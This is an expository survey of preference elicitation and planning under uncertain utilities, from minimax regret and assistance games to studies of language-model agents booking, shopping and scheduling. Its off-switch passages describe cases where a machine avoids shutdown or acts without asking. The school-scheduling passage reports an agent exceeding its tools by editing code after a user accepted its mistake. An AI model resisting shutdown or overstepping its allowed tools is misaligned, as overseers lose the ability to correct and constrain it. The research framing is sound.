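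Suppose a traveller either cares only about comfort or cares equally about comfort and speed, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Plan P scores 0.8 for comfort and 0.1 for speed, while Plan Q scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the weights must add up to 1, the weights on comfort and speed are either (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), and P has the higher expected utility, 0.625 to 0.600. If their squares must add up to 1 instead, the second pair becomes about (0.71, 0.71), and Q has the higher expected utility, about 0.75 to 0.72.

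A designer could instead give every function the same range over the plans that are actually available, which selects B in the example with three outcomes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* argues that because only the available options matter when a planner knows the utility function, it would be perverse for the others to matter when the planner is uncertain. But this rule treats today's choice as equally important to the user under every hypothesis. If she barely minds whether she gets A or B under Hypothesis 2, the rule exaggerates her preference. Adding or withdrawing a plan can also change the ranges, so a new plan can reverse the planner's ranking of two old ones.

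The scale of each possible utility function doesn't matter if one plan is best under all of them. Otherwise, the planner needs two reference outcomes whose difference in utility it can treat as equally large under every function, and it must keep the same two outcomes when the available plans change. Money could provide such a unit. Suppose the planner gives two hypotheses about the user's utilities probabilities of 45% and 55%, and an extra pound is worth the same to her under both. If she would pay £100 to get plan A instead of plan B under the first, and £60 to get B instead of A under the second, the planner should choose A, because the expected gain from A is £45 and the expected gain from B is £33. If she would pay £100 for her preferred plan under either hypothesis, the planner should choose B, because the expected gains are £55 for B and £45 for A.

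In the case of the flight and the train, the reference outcomes are taking the flight and being stranded. Every possible traveller likes the flight best and being stranded least, but the planner also has to assume that the difference between the two matters as much to a traveller who likes the train as to one who doesn't. This assumption is plausible for a single traveller on a single evening.

### Ruling plans out

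Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. If one plan is better than another under every possible utility function, the planner can discard the worse plan without deciding how much influence each function should have.

In *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013, presented in 1997), Ha and Haddawy consider a planner that knows how the user scores each attribute but not how she weights them. In one of their examples, someone in Wisconsin wants a winter holiday that is warm and not too far away. The Caribbean is warmer and closer than Siberia. If her utility is additive, the Caribbean is better whatever the weights, because each holiday's expected utility is a weighted sum of its expected scores and no weight is negative.

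This reasoning can fail when attributes interact. Ha and Haddawy give a numerical counterexample, which we can present as a choice between two holidays for someone who wants good weather and good diving together. Her utility is the product of the two scores:

| Weather | Diving | Utility | Probability, Holiday 1 | Probability, Holiday 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
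| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/2 |

Holiday 1 has an expected score of 1/2 on each attribute, and Holiday 2 has 5/12. But Holiday 1 never provides both attributes at once, so its expected utility is 0, while Holiday 2's is 1/18. Ha and Haddawy prove that a plan with better expected scores on every attribute is also better overall if the attributes vary independently under each plan. They assume that the user's attitude to risk on each attribute doesn't depend on the levels of the others, but they don't assume that utility is additive.

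When too many plans remain, the planner can ask about one trade-off at a time. Suppose Plan P scores 0.8 for comfort, 0.3 for speed and 0.5 for price, and Plan Q scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Neither is better on every attribute. If the user says that comfort matters twice as much to her as speed, the planner can merge the two into a single score, 2 · comfort + speed, which is 1.9 for P and 1.4 for Q. Since the plans score the same for price, the planner can discard Q without learning how much she cares about price.

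Ha and Haddawy choose which trade-off to ask about by measuring how similarly each pair of attributes ranks the remaining plans. Attributes that rank the plans in opposite orders leave many comparisons undecided, so asking about a trade-off between them is likely to eliminate more plans. The process stops when the user is happy to choose from the remaining plans. Ha and Haddawy added this method to the DRIPS planner, which could not take in more preferences once it had discarded the dominated plans. They applied it to the treatment of deep venous thrombosis (blood clots in deep veins).

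A plan can also be worse than some rival under every admissible utility function, even if no single rival is better under all of them. The middling apartment in the earlier example was such a case, because at every admissible weight either the quiet apartment or the central one was better. Benabbou and Perny, in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, test for this with a *linear program*, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The test looks for a utility function consistent with the user's answers under which the plan is at least as good as all its rivals. If there is none, the planner can drop the plan.

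### Limiting the greatest regret

If several plans remain and the planner has no probabilities for the utility functions, it can't calculate an average. It can instead choose the plan that limits how badly the user could do compared with the best available plan. For a set *U* of possible utility functions, a plan's greatest regret is:

MR(d, U) = max over u in U of [ EU(best plan for u, u) − EU(d, u) ]

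*Minimax regret* selects the plan for which this number is smallest.

Suppose the planner knows only that the traveller's utility for the train, *u*, is between 0.5 and 0.9. The flight again has an expected utility of 0.8. If the planner books the train, she loses at most 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 compared with the flight, when *u* = 0.5. If it books the flight, she loses at most 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 compared with the train, when *u* = 0.9. The planner therefore books the flight, because its maximum loss is smaller.

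A planner that assigns probabilities to the possible utilities might choose differently. If *u* is 0.9 with probability 7/8 and 0.5 with probability 1/8, its mean is 0.85, so the train is better on average. Minimax regret does not use these probabilities, so it guards against the traveller who dislikes trains, however unlikely she is.

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, acknowledge that people often consider the criterion too cautious. They defend it partly because a reasonable prior over complicated utility functions is hard to construct and slow to compute with, while upper and lower bounds are much easier to obtain. They also argue that a plan that does well on average may not satisfy a user for whom it turns out to be far from the best. Companies that buy goods through automated auctions,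 for example, have objected to missing possible savings even when the odds of doing so were low. A plan's greatest regret gives them a guaranteed limit on how much they could lose by not choosing the best plan. It also limits the average loss under any probabilities the planner might later adopt.

Another objection is that adding an option the planner doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose the train's utility is 0.9 if the traveller likes trains and 0.65 if not. The train's greatest regret is then 0.15 and the flight's is 0.1, so the planner books the flight. Now the railway adds a sleeper service, with a utility of 1 if the traveller likes trains and 0 if not. The flight's greatest regret rises to 0.2, while the train's stays at 0.15 and the sleeper's is 0.8, so the planner books the ordinary train instead of the flight.

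Discarding plans first can also change the result. Before the landlord improved the windows, the quiet and central apartments each had a greatest regret of 0.12, and the middling one had 0.11. A planner using minimax regret would therefore choose the middling apartment, though it isn't the best choice under any admissible weight. The coin toss between the quiet and central apartments lowers the greatest regret to 0.06. If the planner can't use a coin toss, the designer has to decide whether to accept a safe compromise that is never the best choice.

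Using regret doesn't avoid the problem of scale either. With outcomes A, B and C, the greatest regret is 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so the planner chooses A. After the designer removes C and stretches the utility functions, A and B both have a greatest regret of 1.

### Finding the plan and the next question

With two tickets, the calculation takes a few seconds by hand. A car-rental service may have billions of possible combinations of car and rental terms, each of which could be the planner's choice or the alternative that makes the user regret that choice. Boutilier and colleagues make the calculation manageable by using generalized additive utility with upper and lower bounds on each number in its terms.

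To find the greatest regret from choosing one option over a particular rival, the planner sets the rival's utility values to their upper bounds and the chosen option's to their lower bounds. Any values the two options share cancel, so when the planner compares fish, white wine and fruit with fish, white wine and cheese, the value of fish with white wine doesn't matter, however uncertain it is. Suppose white wine with fruit is worth between 0.1 and 0.3, and white wine with cheese between 0 and 0.15. Then the user loses at most 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05 in utility if the planner chooses fruit.

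The planner can't compare every option with every rival, so it builds up a short list of rivals:

1. Start the list with any one rival.
2. Find the option whose greatest regret is smallest when only the rivals on the list count.
3. Search all the options for the rival that would make the user regret this choice most.
4. If that regret is larger than the figure from the second step, add the rival to the list and return to the second step. Otherwise, stop.

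The second step gives a lower bound on the minimax regret, since it leaves out some rivals. The third gives an upper bound, since the planner could always stop and recommend this option. When the two bounds are equal, the planner has found the minimax-regret choice. If time runs out earlier, the upper bound is still the most the user could lose by taking this option.

In a version of the car-rental problem described earlier, the planner needed only 63 rivals and 15 seconds. It needed seven rivals and half a second for a house-buying problem with about 48 million combinations.

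If the greatest regret is still too high, the planner asks another question. In the simplest strategy that Boutilier and colleagues tested, the planner finds the number with the widest gap between its bounds and asks whether the true value is above the midpoint. This guarantees progress, but halving the guaranteed limit on regret can take one question per number, and the utility function for car rental had 435 numbers. Many of these questions concern combinations that no available car has.

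With the *current solution* strategy, the planner considers only the numbers that affect the recommended option and its strongest rival, and asks about the one with the widest range of possible values. An answer that raises the recommended option's value or lowers the rival's reduces the regret between the two. In simulations of car rental, this strategy cut the greatest regret from 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% after 80 questions, and almost to zero after 160. For house buying, the greatest regret fell from 40% to under 5% after about 120 questions.

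Choosing each car-rental question took 83 seconds on average, too long for a conversation. When Boutilier and colleagues limited the calculation to five seconds, the questions were virtually as good. Another strategy worked almost as well in a tenth of a second, without calculating regret. Its questions were about the option with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility. However, the simulated users always answered correctly, and the planner was given the attributes that belonged in each term. Eighty questions is also far too many for most people hiring a car, though perhaps not for someone choosing a house.

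The midpoint isn't always the best threshold to ask about. If the train's utility is between 0.5 and 0.9, the midpoint is 0.7, but only a question about the break-even value of 0.8 settles the choice whatever the answer. Wang and Boutilier show how to find the exact best threshold when the planner has a modest number of plans. It is quick to find because the minimax regret after each answer, plotted against the threshold, is a series of straight line segments.

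An example helps compare three ways of scoring a question. Suppose a train, a bus and a ferry are all certain to run, and each could have any utility from 0 to 1. Whichever the planner books, the regret could be as high as 1. If the planner asks whether the train's utility is above 0.5 and the user says yes, it can book the train with a regret of at most 0.5. If she says no, the regret could still be 1, because whichever option the planner books could have a utility of 0 while another has a utility of 1.

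- Scoring a question by its worse answer makes every question look useless here, so the planner stops asking.
- Scoring it by the plain average of the two answers favours asking whether the train's utility is above 1. A "yes" would end the search, but it is impossible, so the planner learns nothing and asks again.
- Weighting each answer by its probability avoids both traps. If every value is equally likely, a threshold of *t* gives an expected improvement of t(1 − t), which is largest at 0.5.

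The third method did considerably better than the other two in the experiments. It requires a probability for each answer, so the planner has to assume something about which utilities are likely when it chooses questions, even if it then chooses the plan by regret alone.

A user may find it easier to compare two complete options than to answer a standard gamble. Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking her to compare the recommended option with its strongest rival. If she prefers the recommendation, her regret relative to that rival falls to zero. They did not test this, but show how to calculate regret when her answers constrain several numbers at once. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2007) proposes further types of question and explains what they mean when the terms of a utility function overlap.

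### Decisions made in sequence

A planner that acts over time has to choose a whole policy. Benabbou and Perny describe a small decision tree with eight policies, only three of which could be optimal before the planner asks anything.

The planner finds these policies by working backwards from the last decisions. At each decision point, it compares the ways of continuing and drops any that no possible utility function favours. This is safe because of the independence axiom. If each possible utility function favours some other continuation at this point, it also favours that continuation as part of a longer policy that is otherwise the same. The user's later answers can't make a dropped continuation the best choice, because they only shrink the set of possible utility functions.

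Even after this pruning, the number of policies can in the worst case grow in proportion to 2 raised to the power 2ᵈ, where *d* is the depth of the tree. At a depth of five, that figure is about four billion. Benabbou and Perny therefore ask questions during the backward search, so that the planner can drop more continuations before they multiply.

Suppose the user can accept a regret of at most 0.06, and no path through the tree contains more than three decisions. The planner asks questions at each decision point until the regret there is at most 0.02, keeps one continuation with the smallest maximum regret, and moves back to the previous decision. The regrets along a path then add up to at most 0.06. The planner uses standard gambles to ask about single outcomes, because policies with many possible results are hard to compare. Each question is about the outcome whose utility has the widest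 remaining range, and uses the midpoint of that range. The regret at a decision point provably reaches its target by the time every relevant range has narrowed to half that target, which is 0.01 in this example.

The same ideas apply when the planner has a reward function and the rewards are uncertain. The expected total reward of a policy is each state's reward multiplied by the expected number of visits to that state, added up over all states. Later visits count for less if the planner uses discounting. This is a weighted sum, like expected utility, so the planner can use the mean rewards if it will learn nothing more before it finishes. If it has only bounds on the rewards, it can choose the policy that minimizes the greatest possible regret.

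Suppose the driver must choose between a toll road, which takes 40 minutes and costs £5, and a free coast road, which takes 60 minutes. If a pound is worth between two and five minutes to her, the toll road is equivalent to a free trip of 50 to 65 minutes. It could be up to five minutes worse than the coast road or up to ten minutes better, so a planner using minimax regret chooses the toll road.

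### Leaving the choice to the user

In all these methods, the planner makes the final choice. But the exchangeable train ticket was worth more than the mean utilities implied, because it left the last decision to someone who knew what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues built a general model around this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine both act and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine can learn from what she does, and its best policy may include asking, waiting or helping a little before it is sure what she wants.

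The person's best behaviour changes too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that she can sometimes do better by acting in a way that teaches the machine what she values, even if this lowers her utility at first. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as she would if nobody were learning from her.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), they use a small game of this kind to ask when a machine would let a person stop it. Suppose the planner is considering a non-refundable ticket. Let *U* be the utility of the booking to the user, compared with 0 for no booking. The planner can book at once, switch itself off, or propose the booking and let her decide. If she always knows what is best for her, the three choices are worth:

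- Book at once: E[U]
- Switch off: 0
- Propose and wait: E[max(U, 0)]

The third value is never lower than either of the others, because she allows the booking when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Suppose *U* is 0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.4 with probability 0.3. Booking at once is worth 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09, but waiting is worth 0.21. The difference of 0.12 is the expected loss she prevents by stopping bad bookings.

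This advantage disappears when the planner is certain whether *U* is positive or negative, since it then learns nothing from her decision. The advantage also shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.177, and if she is wrong more than about 36% of the time, the planner should book at once. With an error rate of 10%, the planner should stop consulting her once it is more than about 92% sure that the booking is good. This threshold is lower if interrupting her reduces her utility.

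A planner that has learned the user's utilities well has less reason to defer to her, which does her little harm if its beliefs are accurate but is dangerous if it is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes cases in which a programmer's error in the possible reward functions removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the set of possible functions leaves out the user's real one, the planner may take her objection for a mistake, even when it is uncertain which function in the set is hers.

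The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that a machine with exactly the right goal, assisting a perfectly rational person, should sometimes avoid being switched off. Suppose the planner has just read that the airline has cancelled tonight's flight, but the traveller hasn't heard and would reject a train ticket. If the planner can't tell her in time, it serves her better by booking the train without asking. The paper also finds that allowing limited communication can make the machine defer less often, even though the two are better off overall.

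In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives deference its own utility function and ranks it above the task, rather than relying on uncertainty to produce deference. The machine should therefore still defer when it is confident about what the user wants. The drawback is that it will also defer when she is mistaken, as with the cancelled flight.

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan while it is still unsure what she is building. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish. However,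 misplaced blocks are easy to remove, so a wrong guess in Minecraft does much less harm than buying the wrong non-refundable ticket.

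## Language-model agents that hold no explicit utility function

The planners described so far store a user's values as numbers, even when the right numbers are uncertain, but many newer agents store no such numbers. For example, when a user writes "Get me to the other city tonight, nothing too expensive", a large language model, a system trained to continue text, searches a booking site and buys a train ticket. It produces each search and click much as it would produce a sentence, without having to work out what the train is worth to the user.

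### What the agent knows about its user

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, describe such an agent as a rule that gives each possible action a probability:

π(action | situation, memory, p)

Here *p* is whatever the agent holds about the user's preferences. In a classical planner, it would be a utility function. In a language-model agent, it can take several forms:

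| Form | Example | How it reaches the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "No flights before eight" | The model reads it with the request |
| Conversation | She turns down a bus as too slow | The model reads the exchange so far |
| Stored memory | A note that she missed a tight connection in May | Software finds the note and adds it to the model's input |
| Persona | "A frugal parent who likes trains" | The model reads it as a description of the person it acts for |
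| Preference vector | A list of numbers fitted to her past ratings | The numbers steer or score the model's output |

The first four usually reach the model as text, so a preference can affect the choice only if it is in the text the model reads at that moment. If the search through stored memories doesn't return the note about May, the agent will plan as though she had never missed a connection.

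A preference vector looks more like a utility function. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) mentions a method that represents each person by her own weights on a shared set of reward functions. But developers often fit such weights to people's judgements of a model's replies, and a user may like how a reply describes a trip without liking the trip.

Xu and colleagues define the aim of personalization as finding the policy with the highest expected reward for the user, which has the same form as maximizing expected utility. This is a standard for judging the agent from outside. The model doesn't have to calculate the reward, and usually nobody has written it down.

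In a review of other researchers' experiments, Reusens and colleagues cite findings that models follow an assigned persona inconsistently, especially when its preferences are uncommon, and that they may fall back on stereotypes. For example, an agent told that its user is a retired teacher may book what it associates with retired teachers rather than what that person would prefer.

### From a description to a choice

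A numerical weight on price determines how much extra travel time a planner accepts for a cheaper train, but a language model told to be "frugal" has to interpret the word. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, tested how web agents interpret such instructions. They copied parts of six kinds of website, including a shop, a flight search and a hotel service, and set 14 tasks on the copies, such as buying headphones or flying from Chicago to Los Angeles. Three of the agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the fourth was OpenAI's Operator. The instructions named one of six broad values (such as frugality or tradition), one of six narrower preferences (such as vegan food or saving money), or neither. The agent reached the final page in 427 runs, about 76% of the total.

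The instructions changed what the agents did. Agents given a narrow preference tended to go straight to the matching filter, while those given a broad value more often explained what that value meant for the options on the page. Action sequences were also more similar between two runs with the same instructions than between two runs with different instructions, although the similarity was low in both cases (0.17 against 0.08, where 1 means the same mix of steps).

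Agents didn't always act on what they wrote about a user's values. When asked to pick a coffee shop for someone who values tradition, agents said they would look for family-owned or long-established places, then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. When buying headphones for a frugal user, they consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge and called the choice frugal, even though comparable pairs without a badge cost less.

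A language-model agent's choices may fit no utility function over what the user receives. Suppose two pairs of headphones are equally good, but one is $80 and the other $90. The agent buys the $80 pair when neither has a badge, but buys the $90 pair when the shop adds a badge to it. Quality and price haven't changed, so any utility function of those two alone would rank the pairs the same way both times. A designer could account for the switch by counting the badge as part of the outcome, but the badge doesn't change what the user receives.

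Developers often run language models at a setting that draws each next word at random from the likely ones, so the same request can lead to different tickets. A logistic choice rule can allow for this randomness if the odds depend on stable differences between the options, but not if they shift with the wording of the request. Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that models' economic rationality is highly sensitive to wording. They also cite a study in which larger and more recent models had more stable preferences than smaller and older ones. Newer agents may therefore come closer to behaving as if they had one utility function, though not necessarily the user's.

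### Writing the objective down

A designer can instead have the language model edit an explicit objective and leave the optimization to a solver, a program that searches for the best solution to a mathematical problem. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, built an agent of this kind for a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco. Ten schools with 5,857 students must each start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which allows 59,049 schedules. The solver looks for the schedule with the smallest value of:

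α · (students at the busiest start time) + β · (average change from current start times)

The first term stands for the cost of buses and the second for disruption to families. The language model can't rewrite this formula. It has four tools, which let it require or forbid a start time for one school, change the two weights, cap either quantity, and remove an earlier restriction.

In one conversation, a simulated principal of Everett Middle School has obtained a 9:30 start but worries that other schools' times are changing too much. The agent keeps Everett at 9:30 and asks the solver for an average change of at most 16 minutes. No schedule meets both conditions, so the agent tells the principal about the trade-off and offers to relax the limit, try Everett at 8:40, or protect particular schools from disruption.

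Another version of the agent wrote its own code. It suggested to the same simulated principal that some schools be left without a start time, and the principal, who had no way to spot the mistake, agreed. The agent then changed the code so that one school no longer needed a start time. It couldn't have done this with the four tools. But the tools also limit what a user can express. None of them records how strongly she prefers 8:40 to 7:50 for her own school, so the agent can only require a time, forbid it or leave it open.

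Drossman and colleagues measured how close such conversations come to what a user wants by giving each simulated user a hidden utility function with three weighted goals: a convenient time at one school, a limit on the busiest start time, and a limit on the average change. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A schedule that gives the school its second-best time (worth half) and meets only the first limit has a utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.55. If the best possible schedule has a utility of 0.8, the agent's score is 0.55/0.8, or about 0.69.

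They wrote 109 such functions and combined each with two ways of talking, vague or precise, and two kinds of feedback, which made 436 users. Each of them talked to eight versions of the agent, which produced 3,488 conversations. Four of the versions ran on GPT-4.1, which also played their users, and the other four ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-5. With GPT-4.1, the version with the four tools obtained these results:

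| | Average score | Found a best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting schedule | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| One message and one reply | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| The same, but the user tries to say everything at once | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Full conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

The conversations took about 6.5 turns on average. The average of 0.93 includes the 65% of conversations that succeeded. The other 35% must have averaged about 0.80, so those users lost roughly a fifth of the utility they could have had.

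A general-purpose version, with no description of the problem and no special tools, found a best schedule in 31.4% of conversations. It often tried schedules one at a time instead of setting up an optimization problem. With GPT-5, its success rate rose to 44.7%, while the version with tools reached 63.3%, about the same as before. Part of the benefit of an explicit objective may therefore shrink as models improve, at least on problems small enough to search by trial and error.

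The experiment made it easier to find a best schedule through conversation than it would be with a real principal. The simulated users could check any schedule against their utility function and learn whether it was the best possible, while a real principal can like a schedule without knowing that a better one exists. The score also counted the best schedule that came up at any point. Feedback made a large difference. Precise users whose check explained what was wrong found a best schedule 76.1% of the time, compared with 44.0% for vague users who got only a yes or no.

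### When the user hasn't said enough

A planner with an explicit model represents missing information as a range or a distribution and can calculate whether it matters, but an agent that works from text has to notice that something is missing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models notice. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B, were given lists of preferences and asked 30 queries for each type of question. Some queries could be answered from the list. For the others, the correct reply was that the list did not determine the answer.

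The models did much worse on the questions without an answer, and accuracy fell to nearly zero in several settings. Of these questions, they did best when an item was missing from the list and worst when every item was there and they had to work out that the stated preferences didn't settle the comparison.

The earlier choice between a bed on one overnight journey and better seats on three short ones is a comparison of this kind, even if the user ranks the bed above each of the seats. In such cases, all four models almost always applied a *lexicographic* rule, which compares the best item in each bundle first. They would therefore have chosen the bed. They applied the rule even when this meant preferring one item to 20, and they seldom mentioned that it was an assumption. If the values add up, and the bed is worth 0.3 to her and each seat 0.2, the rule gives her only half the utility she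 could have had.

Other questions gave only some of the comparisons between options, so the models had to use transitivity. If the user prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the ferry, then the user prefers the train to the ferry. But if the user has compared the train only with the bus, and the ferry only with a coach, their preference between the train and the ferry can't be inferred. In such cases Claude and Gemini often either picked an option anyway, for example by counting how many comparisons each option had won, or rejected the list as faulty. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake of saying there was no answer even when a chain of comparisons supplied one.

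Offering "not enough information" as an answer choice helped overall. On these chains of comparisons, it made Gemini better at recognizing when the answer did not follow, but it led Claude to choose that option even when the answer did follow. An agent with Claude's bias would keep asking its user questions she had already answered.

These tests used lists of 50 or more items, far longer than most travellers would write, and the models could not ask questions. They could still have said that the answer was open. Counting a reply as correct when the model stated its assumption barely changed the results.

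### Preferences that appear during the task

People also leave things out because they haven't thought of them yet. The experiments in *ACCORD* (2026) covered four kinds of preference, each of which can come up when someone books a flight:

- The user has a fixed requirement, such as the date, but mentions it only if the agent asks.
- She would like a direct flight but is willing to give it up.
- She sets a budget that no flight meets, and will name a higher one when she learns this.
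- She realizes that she wants checked luggage only when the agent mentions a fare that includes it.

The researchers wrote 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, with about five preferences per shopping task and eleven per travel task. GPT-5.1 played the user under rules about when to reveal each preference. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with up to 20 turns of dialogue. Claude did best overall, but it never satisfied every preference in more than about 29% of shopping tasks or 21% of travel tasks. Its average scores with the standard prompt, where 1 means full satisfaction, were:

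| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible at first | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by new information | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Agents score high on flexible preferences partly because they get some credit even when they fail to satisfy them. Triggered preferences were the hardest for every model in shopping, where no agent scored above 0.30 on them. In travel, six of the ten combinations of model and prompt scored lower on preferences that were impossible at first than on triggered ones, although the paper calls triggered preferences the hardest for every model in both settings.

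If a planner has a utility function that includes how much the user values an extra pound, it can choose among more expensive flights without a new negotiation when none fits the budget. A triggered preference, which emerges only when the user sees an option, is harder for any planner to handle, because nobody can ask about the utility of an attribute that isn't in the model. An agent could look for features on which the leading options differ, such as luggage, and mention these before it books. This resembles asking only questions that could change the decision.

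The researchers tried a second prompt, which made the agent state before every step whether it had unresolved doubts to raise with the user. This barely helped the GPT and Claude agents. In travel, Claude sent an average of 7.5 messages instead of 4.5, but its overall score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. The Llama agent asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of travel tasks, down from 95.7%. Asking more questions doesn't help if the agent can't tell which ones matter. The explicit methods have an advantage here because they can assign a value to each question.

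None of these tasks includes a user whose tastes change. The simulated user's script contains all her preferences from the start, and the rules only control when she reveals them. If a real user became vegan last month, the agent's notes about her may include both a favourite steakhouse and a recent order of lentils. Unless the notes have dates, the agent can't tell which is out of date.

### Whose interests enter the choice

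When the user gave no guidance about her values, the agents in the 14 web tasks leaned towards low prices and high ratings. All the milk they bought was in the cheapest 40% of the range, and the headphones were at about the ninth percentile of price. The preference for low prices was weaker for shoes, which averaged $44.26 compared with $50.09 for all suitable pairs. These figures are rough because there were only 55 runs without guidance, or about four per task. But a user who wanted good headphones and forgot to say so would have received some of the cheapest in the shop.

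Developers influence these defaults, often without intending to. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that common training methods reward short solutions, so an agent stops at the first item it can justify. Reusens and colleagues cite a study in which updating a model substantially changed which products agents bought. An update could therefore change what an agent buys for a user even though her tastes are the same.

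Agents took about half as many steps on pages with discount and bestseller badges as on pages without them. When GPT-4o was given the user's stated value, its average fell from 5.9 steps to 2.6. The badges appeared in six of the 14 tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves, although it remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task. Operator's steps fell less, and the drop was not statistically significant. The agents' choices matched the user's stated value less often when they took fewer steps.

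A seller may also talk to the agent directly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loyal Agents* that developers train models to be helpful and honest, which doesn't specify whose interests a model should protect. If a landlord asks how much the user could pay, a candid answer helps the landlord at the user's expense. In one of their rental negotiations, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and the constraints on her lease. In financial advice scenarios, it changed its recommendation in response to invented endorsements and false urgency.

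They trained three small models to avoid both mistakes. To teach a model to keep secrets, they have it write several replies to the other party. A second language model, which can't see the user's private facts, reads each reply and tries to infer them. A third judges how much of the private information it recovered, *L*, and how far the reply advanced the user's task, *U*. Both are between 0 and 1, and the reward is:

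R = U − 0.5 · L

Replies that score above the group's average become more likely. Suppose the user's private facts are her budget, the end date of her current lease and her dislike of stairs, with severity weights of 3, 2 and 1. A reply that reveals only the budget has a leakage of 3/6 = 0.5. If it scores 0.67 for progress, its reward is 0.42, while a reply with the same progress score that reveals nothing gets 0.67.

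To teach resistance to manipulation, they mix planted claims with genuine evidence and ask the model to choose an option. It gets most of its reward for choosing the option that the genuine evidence supports, and the rest for giving reasons that rest on that evidence. The test results, in percent, were:

| Model | Leakage | Progress on the task | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before → after | 58 → 19 | 52 → 60 | 54 → 66 |
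| Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | 37 → 6 | 58 → 63 | 59 → 71 |
| Marin-8B, before → after | 57 → 13 | 51 → 62 | 52 → 80 |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 19 | 65 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extra training | 11 | 66 | 88 |

Leakage fell sharply, and more than four-fifths of the reduction remained when Huang and colleagues tested two of the models against a different opponent. The models don't seem to have achieved this by lying. In samples of 500 replies per model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. When the trained models did leak, they often did so by adding a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

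Resistance to manipulation improved less evenly. Prompting the untrained Qwen model to reason about loyalty raised its correct decisions to 73%, more than the training did, but its leakage stayed at 54%. The larger commercial models made more correct decisions than any of the trained models.

The benchmark supplies the user's constraints and preferences, so none of this training teaches an agent to find out what she wants. An agent that wrongly believes she cares most about price could still rent her the wrong apartment, even if it kept her budget secret and ignored every false endorsement.

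### Simulated users as evidence

In the school and *ACCORD* experiments, a language model played the user. The web tasks and the questions about preference lists had no user, only a label or a list. An advantage of simulating the user is that researchers can know the utility function exactly and calculate how much an agent's choice falls short. They can't do this with a person, whose answers may depend on how researchers word their questions.

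For the same reason, a simulated user is easier to serve. Its hidden weights stay the same throughout the conversation, whatever the agent proposes, but in the earlier experiment on Gaucher's disease, the search procedure alone substantially shifted people's average utilities. An agent might well change a person's utilities by talking them into liking its first proposal, which it could not do to a fixed utility function.

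The simulated users are also personas, and may drift towards common tastes as other personas do. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user in half of the school conversations, including those that produced the 65% success rate, so the user's hints may have been unusually easy for the agent to interpret. In *ACCORD*, GPT-5.1 played the user for every agent, including the one that ran on GPT-5.1.

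Simulation can also make agents look worse. The simulated shoppers never volunteer several preferences at once. They reveal a triggered preference only when the agent mentions exactly the right feature, whereas a real traveller might remember her suitcase without being prompted.

Direct comparisons with people are scarce, though the Minecraft study described earlier used human players. *ACCORD* acknowledges that real users are noisier than simulated ones and cites a 2026 paper by Seshadri and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, whose subtitle calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users". Huang and colleagues had four people rate 120 cases from their tests. The ratings correlated well with the automatic judge's scores, at 0.78 for leakage and 0.74 for progress on the task. This supports the automatic scoring, but the raters weren't users with something at stake.

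The experiments are therefore better evidence of differences between agents than of how well any of them would serve a person. Conversation plausibly works better than a single message for real principals too, because they also leave things out. The 65% figure depends on users who can recognize the best schedule when they see it. The four experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.
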